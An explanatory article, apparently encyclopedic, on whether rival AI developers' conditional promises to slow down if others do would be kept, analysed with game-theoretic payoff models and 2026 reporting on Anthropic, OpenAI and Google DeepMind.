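# Conditional commitments between rival AI developers: whether each would keep its promise to slow down if the others do

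## What a conditional promise between AI developers is

A conditional commitment is a promise to do something if, and only if, certain others do it too. In AI policy, the term covers offers by frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, to slow that work down if their rivals do the same. These companies, also called labs, include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A lab may want to slow down because it fears that AI is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe. But if it slows down alone, it gives up its place to a competitor that may be less careful, and the world gains little time.

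One such offer appeared on 4 June 2026 in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote for the company's research institute. They reported that AI systems were doing a growing share of the work of building AI, and warned that this could end in recursive self-improvement, meaning systems that design and build their own successors. They thought it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing down or pausing, and they made something like a conditional promise. If developers had systems for checking on each other, they wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", so long as other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), this made Anthropic the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way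 to pause.

### What the June statement leaves open

Favaro and Clark want the "other developers" to be several well-resourced labs in several countries, but they don't name the labs or say how many. This omission matters most for China. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (reproduced in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, on the forum LessWrong). If a lab nine months behind counts as "near the frontier", Anthropic doesn't have to slow down until Chinese companies join. If it doesn't count, those companies can catch up while the leaders wait, and Favaro and Clark warn that a slowdown which lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe.

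They also write that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but they specify none of the three. Earlier proposals show what such terms could look like. In Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), the trigger is a capability. If a model can, say, walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer delays its work until certain protections are in place. That promise doesn't depend on what rivals do, so a lab can keep it alone. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, is closer to what Anthropic has in mind. Its scheme lets developers resume only once they reach certain safety thresholds, and it has four versions, enforced by public pressure, by collective agreement among developers, by a single auditor who tests everyone's models, or by law. In the auditor version,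 one failed model stops every participant, which is a far more definite trigger than anything in the June text.

The phrase "We expect that we would" is a forecast of Anthropic's own behaviour. If the forecast turns out wrong, Anthropic has misjudged itself, but nobody can quite accuse it of breaking its word. Three months later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with employee-like access inside a lab. That is a commitment that doesn't depend on rivals, but it covers access rather than the speed of the work, and it is easier to carry out than slowing down. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) was calling a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" while insisting that the industry slow down, though he added that Anthropic would stop if it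 ceased to believe that safe AI was possible. This position is hard to reconcile with the "temporarily pause" half of the June sentence, but it is consistent with the half about slowing.

Outside readers have interpreted the sentence in opposite ways. A contributor to Lawfare took it as a public declaration that a market leader is prepared to halt its most lucrative work if its competitors verifiably do the same, though the sentence states only an expectation. In the newsletter post *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software engineer called it "a pledge that never has to be kept", because one of the rivals would always refuse. That follows only if "other developers" means all of them, which Favaro and Clark neither said nor ruled out. But as long as Anthropic alone decides how many are enough, the engineer's complaint still mostly holds.

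### Commitments, threats and promises

In everyday speech, a commitment is a sincere promise. In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, committing means removing one's own option of doing otherwise, or making that option less attractive. The means of doing this is called a commitment device. It can be a contract with damages, a law, or a bond that the promiser forfeits on breach. Ulysses used one when he ordered his crew to tie him to the mast. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a member of Anthropic's board used the same image in February 2026 to explain why the company preferred more flexible rules to its earlier pledge to pause.

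A promise is credible if its maker will still want to keep it when the time comes, or will have no choice. This is different from whether the maker is sincere when making it. Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing the week before its June statement, and Fortune (2026) reported that some observers suspected the statement was meant to stir up hype. They may have been right, but even a cynical lab's promise is credible if the penalty for breaking it is heavy enough. A sincere lab's promise may not be credible if the lab will later gain enormously by breaking it.

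The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), distinguished promises from threats by when each becomes a burden to its maker. A threat becomes a burden when it fails, because the maker must then carry it out or back down, while a promise becomes one when it succeeds, because the other side has done its part and expects the maker to follow through. "We will slow down if you do" is a promise in this sense, and it also seems to carry a threat to race if the other side does. That threat is credible without further support, and closer to a warning, since a lab whose rival is racing will usually want to race anyway. The difficulty is entirely with the promise, because once the rival has slowed down, the lab that made the offer has its best chance yet to pull ahead.

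### Two labs, four outcomes

An example with invented figures shows how large that temptation can be. Two labs, A and B, start in equal positions. Each can pace, holding its capability work to an agreed rate, or race, going as fast as it can. Winning is worth 100 and coming second is worth 0, but a catastrophe leaves both labs with 0. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both labs pace, 30% if one races and 40% if both race. Labs that make the same choice each win half the time, while a lab that races against a pacing rival wins 90% of the time.

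A lab's expected payoff is the chance that no catastrophe happens, times its chance of winning, times 100.

- If both pace, each gets 0.9 × 0.5 × 100 = 45.
- If both race, each gets 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 = 30.
- If only one races, the racer gets 0.7 × 0.9 × 100 = 63 and its rival gets 0.7 × 0.1 × 100 = 7.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A 45, B 45 | A 7, B 63 |
| **A races** | A 63, B 7 | A 30, B 30 |

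If B paces, A gets 45 points by pacing and 63 by racing. If B races, A gets 7 by pacing and 30 by racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, by 18 points and by 23, and B's payoffs are the same. So both race and get 30 each, although both could have had 45 by pacing. This game is a prisoner's dilemma because each side does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual pacing to mutual racing.

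Mutual racing is also the only Nash equilibrium in the table, meaning the only set of choices from which neither lab can gain by changing its own choice alone. When both labs pace, either can gain 18 points by switching to racing, but this lowers their combined payoff from 90 to 70. The rival loses 38 points, of which 18 go to the racer and 20 are lost to the extra risk of catastrophe.

Axios applied the prisoner's dilemma label to the real labs in July, when it reported on a petition by more than 1,200 employees of AI companies for an international framework that could slow development. Its reason was that any lab or country slowing alone risks defeat. That is true in the table above, where the lone pacer gets 7, but it doesn't establish a prisoner's dilemma. Slowing alone is also the worst outcome in an assurance game, in which each lab would be glad to pace if it knew that the other was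 pacing. The two games differ in the payoff that is 63 in the table. The prisoner's dilemma is the right description only if a lab would rather race even against a rival that keeps its word, and the evidence that labs fear being left behind doesn't settle that.

### Why a bare promise changes nothing

Suppose the two labs talk before they choose, and each promises to pace if the other does. The promises don't change any of the four payoffs. If A believes B, it gets 45 by keeping its promise or 63 by breaking it. If A doesn't believe B, it gets 7 by pacing or 30 by racing. Racing gives A the higher payoff in both cases, so A races, and so does B.

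The promise still fails if the labs act in turn. If B slows down first and A can see it, A gets 45 by slowing down too or 63 by racing, so A races and B gets 7. B can predict this and would rather race and get 30. For the promise to hold on these figures, something must reduce the payoff of a lab that races while its rival slows down by more than 18 points.

In practice such promises can fail in three ways, and a cure for one may do nothing for the others.

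Two labs that have each said "I will if you will" both keep their word if both slow down or if neither does. Each can honestly go on racing while it waits for the other, possibly with neither moving first. The lab that goes first gets 7 instead of 30 if the other fails to follow. Much public agreement fits this pattern. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post, relays an example from Robert Wright's newsletter. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing, and he replied, "I think so." Every lab head could give that answer without any training run slowing down. Favaro and Clark point out that one lab could pause immediately, but they expect this would do little except change which lab is ahead.

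A lab may also break its promise later. Both labs slow down, the arrangement works for a while, and then one of them decides that it would rather have 63 than 45. This can happen even if both meant what they said at the start, because the people in charge change and so does the value of a lead. The labs need a reason to keep to the slowdown, and an agreed starting date doesn't give them one.

The remaining way a conditional promise can fail is that a lab can't tell whether its rivals are slowing down too. Favaro and Clark think this is much harder to verify for AI than for other technologies, because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and whoever carries on in secret could inherit the lead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* accordingly treats the proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control. The employees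 behind the July petition, whose text Fortune (2026) quoted, concede that the world doesn't yet have the technical and governance tools to deliberately control the pace of development across the whole frontier.

Even an honest lab may race if it cannot see that its rival is slowing down, because it may assume the worst. OpenAI described a similar problem in November, when it said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Amodei presents embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any promise about pace. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that his company will admit them too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). If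 the evaluators work as intended, they address this failure directly. They do much less about the other two, because a report that a lab has started to race deters the lab only if somebody acts on it.

### What the example leaves out

More than two labs are at the frontier, and a pact that satisfies most of them can still fail if one stays out. A lab in the lead and a lab nine months behind would also lose different things by slowing down, and the same agreed pace might suit the leader but lock the other into second place.

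The table also assumes that A and B agree about the danger, which real labs may not. Suppose A puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% no matter what anyone does. By its own estimate, A gets 49 whether both pace or both race, so it sees nothing to gain from a pact. It will be puzzled that B wants one and may even suspect a trick.

Perhaps the most questionable simplification is that second place and catastrophe both score 0. Few lab leaders would say they are indifferent between losing a market and losing control of the technology. The more a lab minds the catastrophe, the less it is tempted to race against a pacing rival. The model also assumes that the two labs choose only once, with no government over them and no future dealings to protect.

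The six main answers to whether a conditional promise can hold differ over which of these features to change. The first, and most pessimistic, accepts the table as it stands and concludes that no lab would keep its word. The second disputes the payoffs, arguing that slowing down together already serves each lab's interest, so each needs only assurance that the others will do the same. The third, more technical, is to write the promises so that they refer to one another and each takes effect only if the other does. The fourth is that labs deal with each other repeatedly, so a lab will keep its promise to avoid losing its rivals' cooperation later. The fifth, from decision theory, is that leaders who reason alike will make the same choice, which gives each of them grounds to slow down and to trust the others to do so. The sixth is that only the law can make such promises binding, and that labs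 may need legal protection even to make them, because, as Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains, a court could treat a pact among competitors to slow down as an illegal restriction of output.

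## The view that no lab would keep such a promise

Sceptics accept the payoff table for labs A and B, in which each lab does better by racing whatever the other does. They need only assume that coming first is worth a great deal and that taking care slows a lab down, so they can hold this view without thinking badly of the people in charge. Amodei grants part of the argument in his September essay, writing that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom.

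### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a ceiling µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

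A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A losing team values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 promise each other total safety. The ceiling µ is also 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If both keep the promise, each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team quietly lowers its safety from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point, which adds about 0.01 to its expected payoff. In the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs a 1% risk of disaster, which subtracts 0.005. The team gains overall from this small breach, and the other team has the same reason to commit one. Both keep cutting safety until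 a further cut would lose them as much as it gains, which happens at s = µ/(en), where n is the number of teams. Here s is 0.5, so the chance of disaster has risen from zero to 50% and each team's expected payoff has halved to 0.25.

Extra teams increase the temptation to skimp on safety because each team has a smaller chance of winning, and so less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous. Enmity also increases it because losing hurts more. A high µ reduces it because skill then decides the race and skimping on safety gains little. Once µ reaches en (enmity multiplied by the number of teams), total safety is the equilibrium, and the two teams would keep their promise without any enforcement.

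What the teams know about each other also matters. With µ at 1, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

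In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. When all capabilities are public, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead over the second team allows. If that lead is 0.1 and enmity is 1, the leader's safety level is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. When teams know only their own capability, only the weak ones gamble. Adding teams can then lower the risk, which is an exception to the general rule. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers it from 3% to about 1%, because a weak team is less likely to win.

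The result about knowledge is a problem for conditional promises, because they require labs to learn something about each other's work. If an embedded evaluator reveals that a rival is just behind, the leader may cut corners. But the teams in the model cannot make agreements, and Armstrong and colleagues add that coordination could move them away from the equilibrium and that secrecy can hinder trust. An evaluator could also report whether a lab is keeping to the agreed pace without revealing how advanced its work is.

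### When racing pays

The 2013 model starts with teams that are already racing. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) ask when it makes sense to race at all. They model two countries, such as the United States and China, and assume that each country steers its own companies and that one country is certain to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk.

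The country that comes first receives A and the other receives B. If either has accelerated, both also lose c, which stands for catastrophes such as misuse, loss of control or war. Countries moving at the same pace are equally likely to come first. A country that stays at baseline while the other accelerates comes first with probability x, which is less than one half.

If the rival accelerates, a country pays c whatever it does, so it may as well accelerate too. If the rival stays at baseline, accelerating improves the country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. That gain is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), and the price is c. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when

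(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

With the figures from the two-lab example, A − B is 100 and x is 0.1. The left-hand side is then 40, so racing pays unless the shared cost is above 40 points. (The comparison is rough, because a catastrophe in the labs' example wipes out the prize, whereas RAND's model subtracts a fixed cost.)

When c is larger than the gain, the dilemma disappears and mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium, although mutual acceleration remains one too. So the report supports the sceptics less than its title suggests, because whether the dilemma arises depends on how large both sides think the danger is. Abraham and colleagues expect racing to continue until the countries agree that the risks outweigh the prize and can verify each other's restraint. They also list ways their assumptions might fail. A country that comes second might profit from the leader's work, which would shrink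 A − B, or a racer might cause accidents and a public backlash that slows it down. However, a country that can push the risks onto others has more reason to race.

If rivals can copy a new model within months, a company gains less from being first than the sceptics suppose, so it has less reason to break its promise. But a company may give the harm less weight than a country would, because most of the victims would be neither its owners nor its customers.

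### The last round

People who must deal with each other again often keep promises to protect future gains. But if they know which round is the last, they have no future gains to protect in that round, so they break their promises. Since they expect this, they have no reason to keep their promises in the round before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction.

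Labs don't know which round will be the last, so the promise need not unravel in this way. But AGI could end the game in any round, and Abraham and colleagues build this into a second model. Each round passes without AGI with probability p, and the countries then collect an interim return from their ordinary progress: C each if both stay at baseline, or F for a country that accelerates alone. If the countries fix their strategies at the start, mutual restraint is an equilibrium only when

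((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

If the gain is 40, as before, and c is 20, restraint has to earn at least 2.2 points more per round than accelerating alone when the chance of AGI in each round (p) is 10%, 20 more when it is 50%, and 180 more when it is 90%. A lab that releases better models sooner will probably earn more in the meantime, in which case the condition fails at every value of p. The threat of retaliation can make restraint easier to sustain, but it has little effect when there may be no next round. Abraham and colleagues keep p fixed, though they note that it may rise as research accumulates.

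The problem is worse if the winner gains a decisive lead, because the losers can't punish it afterwards. Suppose labs A and B agree on a penalty of 20 points for a breach, which is enough to deter a lab that would gain 18 by breaking the promise. If the value of winning later rises from 100 to 1,000, the gain from a breach rises to 180. The old penalty is then too small to deter a breach when the other lab most needs the promise kept, and that lab may no longer be able to impose the penalty.

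### How a winner could bind itself

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine this problem for a state. They imagine that the United States is about to acquire AI powerful enough to let it impose its will on everyone else indefinitely, which they call a decisive strategic advantage. They doubt that such an advantage is possible, but fear of one might lead an adversary to attack first. The United States would therefore want to make a credible promise not to threaten other countries' survival or sovereignty.

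On this view, there are two obstacles to keeping the promise. The power shift problem is that a penalty for breaking it may look heavy today but mean nothing to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. The type shift problem is that intentions change, either because new people take office or because power changes the people already in office.

Most of the usual ways to make a promise believable fail against these obstacles. A government can stake its reputation in public, but its voters may not mind if it breaks a promise to an enemy, and foreign states may have lost the means to retaliate. Spending money to prove good faith doesn't work either, because an aggressive state would spend it too. It also wants to avoid an attack, and it has even more to gain once the danger has passed. In the basic formal model, no signal lets a rival tell a restrained state from an aggressive one.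 The promise can still hold if a state would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from domination. Both kinds of state would then keep the promise, so the rival doesn't need to know which kind it faces.

One way to create so large a penalty is escrow, in which the state hands assets to a third party and forfeits them if it breaks its word. Patell and Guest suggest AI chips housed in a foreign jurisdiction, which the United States could use remotely and the host could seize or destroy. The chips would not have to be returned on a set date, after which nothing would back the promise. It is still unclear how much the state would have to put in escrow, and a dominant state might take the chips back by force. More speculatively, a state could try to make itself unable to break the promise, by using AI systems that refuse to help with aggression or weapons that fire only in response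 to an attack. Engineers don't yet know how to make AI refuse reliably, and rivals would have to be sure that the state had no secret systems without the restriction and would not build unrestricted ones later. Patell and Guest conclude that a believable promise is difficult when the advantage is certain, and more feasible when rivals doubt that it is coming or that the United States would abuse it.

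A company is in some ways better placed than the state to make a credible promise. It promises not to race for the lead, whereas the state promises not to misuse a lead it already has, so a company's rivals may still have time to respond if it breaks its promise. A government can also fine the company or close its data centres, and may remain strong enough to do so long after the other labs have fallen behind. A deposit held by a third party should therefore work better for a lab than for the state, at least while labs are competing mainly for commercial gain.

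But the government may not be neutral. Patell and Guest point to American military awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and to Chinese military researchers who saw Google DeepMind's work as an extension of American state power. A Chinese lab could reasonably doubt that Washington would punish an American company for beating it. Type shift also affects companies, perhaps more than states, because a board can replace a chief executive in a day. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026 and gained shareholders who had no part in its June statement.

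### A pledge that never falls due

A lab that would break its promise under pressure might still make it if it expected the condition never to be met. The software engineer behind techtrenches.dev made this charge against Anthropic's June statement. The Internet Governance Project, which studies digital policy, gave reasons to expect others to refuse to slow down. It argued that an effective moratorium would need every government and every firm in the industry to take part, that each would have a strong incentive to defect, and that nobody could enforce the agreement against a large state even if they caught it defecting.

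A lab can risk very little by making such a pledge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pledge binds a lab only if five rivals all agree, and that each has an independent 50% chance of agreeing. All five agree about 3% of the time. If slowing down would then leave the lab 18 points worse off, the pledge leaves it about half a point worse off on average, and a lab that intends to cheat loses nothing. So the pledge is poor evidence of good faith. This result depends on requiring all five rivals to agree and on their deciding independently, though one lab's agreement would probably make the next more likely.

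Defenders can reply that rivals still learn from an easily made statement what its maker would accept. Patell and Guest say something similar about diplomacy, where assurances are easy to give and prove little, but can shift beliefs somewhat and make firmer commitments possible. This is a fair point if a rival wants to slow down and lacks only a partner. It does not hold in a prisoner's dilemma, because talk leaves the payoffs unchanged. Rivals also learn little from the June statement, because its terms are so incomplete. Amodei made a more definite offer in September, to admit embedded evaluators, and OpenAI responded with a matching offer, though agreeing to this did not slow either company down.

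Anthropic's later conduct doesn't quite fit the charge. In November Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, and he didn't make the delay conditional on what any rival did. A lab that wanted only the credit for a promise it would never have to keep had no need to do that. The engineer at techtrenches.dev believes Anthropic really did delay something, because it had already disclosed a delay in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. He objects that outsiders can't check the dates and that Anthropic alone decides when the delay ends.

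What Anthropic did for six weeks on its own terms is weak evidence of what it would do if its rivals slowed down and gave it a chance to pull ahead. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei presented the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. He also argued that self-regulation isn't enough, because one company that doesn't comply could endanger the public.

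## The view that slowing together already serves each lab's interest

The sceptics' case depends on a lab getting more by racing against a pacing rival (63) than by pacing alongside it (45). Those who hold the second view dispute the 63, because a catastrophe would ruin the winner along with everyone else. If racing makes catastrophe likely enough, even a selfish lab does better by pacing, as long as its rival paces too.

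In another case, the same two labs have the same chances of winning as before. The risk of catastrophe is still 10% if both slow down, but it is now 60% if one races and 70% if both do. A lone racer gets 0.4 × 0.9 × 100 = 36, and its rival gets 0.4 × 0.1 × 100 = 4. If both race, each gets 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 15.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A 45, B 45 | A 4, B 36 |
| **A races** | A 36, B 4 | A 15, B 15 |

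A does better by matching what B does. It gets 45 by pacing and 36 by racing if B paces, but 4 by pacing and 15 by racing if B races. Mutual pacing is now an equilibrium, but so is mutual racing. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt.

Both labs prefer 45 to 15, but pacing is still risky. Compared with racing, pacing leaves a lab 9 points better off if the rival paces and 11 points worse off if the rival races. If p is the probability that the rival paces, pacing is at least as good as racing when 9p ≥ 11(1 − p), or p ≥ 0.55.

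The game stops being a prisoner's dilemma when the lone racer's risk passes 50%. At 50%, the racer gets 0.5 × 0.9 × 100 = 45, the same as it would get by pacing. Below 50%, a lab whose rival is pacing does better by racing.

Few lab leaders put the risk as high as 50%, but the threshold is that high only because the example scores a catastrophe at 0, no worse than second place. If a lab instead scores it at −K, then at the original risks of 10%, 30% and 40%, mutual pacing is worth 45 − 0.1K and racing alone is worth 63 − 0.3K. Pacing is therefore the better reply to a rival that paces when K is above 90, and the better choice whatever the rival does when K is above 230. A lab that minds a catastrophe about as much as it values winning is in an assurance game even at these lower risks.

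### The case against the prisoner's dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2025) made this argument in *The Manhattan Trap* about states racing to build artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. They called the situation a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) added in *Against racing to AGI* that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a country that speeds up may not be the only one racing for long. Katja Grace was more cautious in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), writing that going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly".

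The calculation is easiest to follow in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay a philosophy teacher posted on LessWrong in August 2026. Two sides, which could be companies or countries, each decide whether to build ASI. If neither builds, both get 0. A side that builds alone loses control of its AI with probability q, and both sides then get D, a large negative number. Otherwise it wins W and the other side loses the same amount. If both build, each is equally likely to build it first, and only the first system matters.

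Building alone is worth (1 − q)W + qD, which is more than the payoff of 0 from mutual restraint only when q is below W/(W + |D|). Below that threshold the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it the game is an assurance game. The threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad.

The harm from losing doesn't appear in this formula, so dreading a rival's victory, however strongly, can't turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. But it does make restraint harder to reach. Suppose W is 1, D is −9 and q is 20%. If the harm from losing is 1, a side should hold back when it thinks the other is at least 44% likely to do so. If the harm is 3, that threshold rises to 62%.

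The essay's author thinks that most of the people in charge already take the danger seriously enough for an agreement to be feasible. Amodei and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, have both given probabilities of doom of 10% or more, and Altman has said that the probability is "not zero". But these figures don't settle whether slowing down serves a lab's interest, because the essay compares building ASI with not building it at all, whereas labs that slow down would go on building. Their interest depends on how much of the risk a slower pace would remove. If the risk is 10% when both labs pace and only 12% when one races, K has to exceed 1,710 before pacing is a lab's better response to the other's pacing.

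### A promise that informs

A promise is worthless in a prisoner's dilemma unless something penalises a breach, but in an assurance game it can work by changing what the rival expects. Suppose A's promise to slow down raises B's estimate of the chance that A will do so from 40% to 60%. B now does better by slowing down too. A then has no reason to break its promise, because its payoff is 45 if it keeps the promise and 36 if it breaks it.

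However, A's promise may not tell B anything. *Language and Coordination Games* (Lo, 2007) describes a disagreement between two game theorists on this point. Joseph Farrell held that people should believe a statement if the speaker would want to act on it once believed. Robert Aumann held that the statement must also be one the speaker would make only if it meant it. A's promise meets Farrell's condition but not Aumann's, because A wants B to believe the promise even if A secretly plans to race. In that case, A gets 36 if B paces and 15 if B races. Aumann concluded that such an agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do" (quoted in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness, 2000).

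Talk seems to help a little more in experiments. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) let people send non-binding messages before playing simple two-player games. The messages moved play towards the better equilibrium, but agreements were fragile when each player wanted the other to cooperate regardless of their own plans. The labs in the table are in the same position. A promise should therefore be more credible if it comes with something that a lab planning to race would hesitate to offer, such as access for embedded evaluators.

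A lab that says it would like everyone to slow down doesn't reveal which game it is playing, because labs would prefer that in the prisoner's dilemma too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Racing to Ruin* that Amodei agreed with Hassabis at Davos about a mutual pause, saying "I would prefer that". Amodei added that it was very hard to have "an enforceable agreement", which suggests that he didn't think a shared preference would be enough.

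### When a leader or a laggard would pause

The labs in the example start level, unlike real ones. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows for a leader and a laggard, although its players are states, not companies. Each state either pauses to make its AI as safe as possible or races. A state that pauses can still win, and without risk. One that races is more likely to win, but if it does, it has a 15% chance of losing control, a figure the paper bases on surveys of AI researchers.

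The outcome depends on four variables:

- the capability gap, which is how far the leader is ahead
- the winner's advantage W, from 0 to 1, where a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W
- the cost of losing control C, which both states bear and which can be larger than the value of winning
- technological uncertainty σ, which makes the result depend less on who is ahead or moving faster.

Let P be a state's chance of winning if both move at the same pace, s the safety level of a racer (0.85) and B = (1 − s)/σ. A state facing a paused rival will pause too if

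C ≥ (W/(1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1.

It will pause even against a racing rival if

C ≥ (sW/(1 − s)) × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1.

With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, one of the paper's own cases, the formulas give these thresholds:

| State | Chance of winning at equal pace | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 88% | none | 1.4 |
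| Either of two equals | 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Laggard | 12% | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Two equal states both race if C is below 1.6 and are in an assurance game if it is between 1.6 and 8.9. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. When one state is well ahead, both race at a C of 1 and both pause at 4. At 2, the leader pauses while the laggard races, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. The leader will probably win anyway, so racing gains it little and exposes it to disaster. The laggard has almost no chance unless it races.

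A smaller prize makes pausing easier. If the prize, W, falls to 0.7, two equal states need a C of only 0.8 to pause together, and doubling σ has about the same effect. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as doubt about whether ASI is possible, but in their formulas one side always builds it, and a larger σ means that the outcome depends more on luck and less on speed.

Companies may give a catastrophe less weight than states would, but Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show that the argument can still hold. They model two firms that care only about profit, so a disaster matters to them only because it would end their profits for good. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of the fastest possible speed of AI development. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own AI improves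 and shrink at rate β as its rival's does.

In the simplest case, the disaster rate is a constant λ whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety. If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain mutual pacing. If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria, as in the assurance game. Above (1 − g)α, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing at all times is not. With α = 2, β = 1 and safety advancing at half the maximum speed (g = 0.5), the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances at 90% of the maximum speed (g = 0.9), they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because the firms give up much less growth by keeping level with safety.

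In this arrangement, the leader waits while the laggard races to catch up, and then both pace themselves. The leader will wait only if safety isn't too far behind. Otherwise it would lose too much by waiting and prefers to keep its lead. The laggard's sprint does no harm in this model because only the most advanced system is dangerous. A leader that thought a careless laggard was dangerous in its own right would have less reason to wait.

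More danger doesn't always produce an assurance game. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players do better in total if both are safe once the maximum private risk passes about 13%. But a player still does better in every round by choosing the unsafe option.

### Labs that disagree about the risk

In these models, both sides see the same danger, and Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs for later work. Suppose A puts the risk at 60% if one lab races and 70% if both do, while B puts it at 30% and 40%. For B, the game is still the original prisoner's dilemma, so it races. If A knows what B believes, it expects 4 from pacing and 15 from racing, so it races too. Both labs would still have preferred mutual pacing, which each values at 45.

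A promise from A doesn't help here, because B wants A to pace. A would need to convince B that the risk is above 50%, or penalise B by more than 18 points. A can't rely on what B says about how worried it is, since a lab that plans to race gains by pretending to be alarmed.

If A doesn't know what B believes, it will certainly race if it thinks there is more than a 45% chance that B is unworried. A much smaller doubt can be enough when some labs are close to the borderline. Suppose each lab knows only that its rival's view comes from the following mix, in which every lab puts the risk ten points higher if both race:

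| Estimated risk if one lab races | Share of labs | Confidence needed to pace |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | never paces |
| 51% | 15% | 94% |
| 54% | 25% | 79% |
| 60% | 50% | 55% |

The unworried 10% of labs always race, so no lab can be more than 90% confident that its rival will slow down. That isn't enough for the labs in the second row, so they race too, and the maximum confidence falls to 75%. The labs in the third row then race, which lowers it to 50%, and so the labs in the last row race as well. Every lab ends up racing, although 90% of them would gladly slow down if they were sure their rival would.

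Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, study the same problem between two states that almost certainly prefer not to arm. They find that even a tiny chance of facing a state that always arms can make an arms race certain. In the labs' case, the collapse requires enough labs near the borderline. If all of the worried 90% put the risk at 60%, they could pace and the doubters would race alone. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, talk is also more useful than Aumann's argument suggests. If states that always arm are rare enough, there is an equilibrium with talk in which an arms race is very unlikely.

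*Racing to Ruin* reaches a similar conclusion about firms that suspect their rival may be the type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, the firms may stop at once or race to the end. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

### Labs that trust themselves

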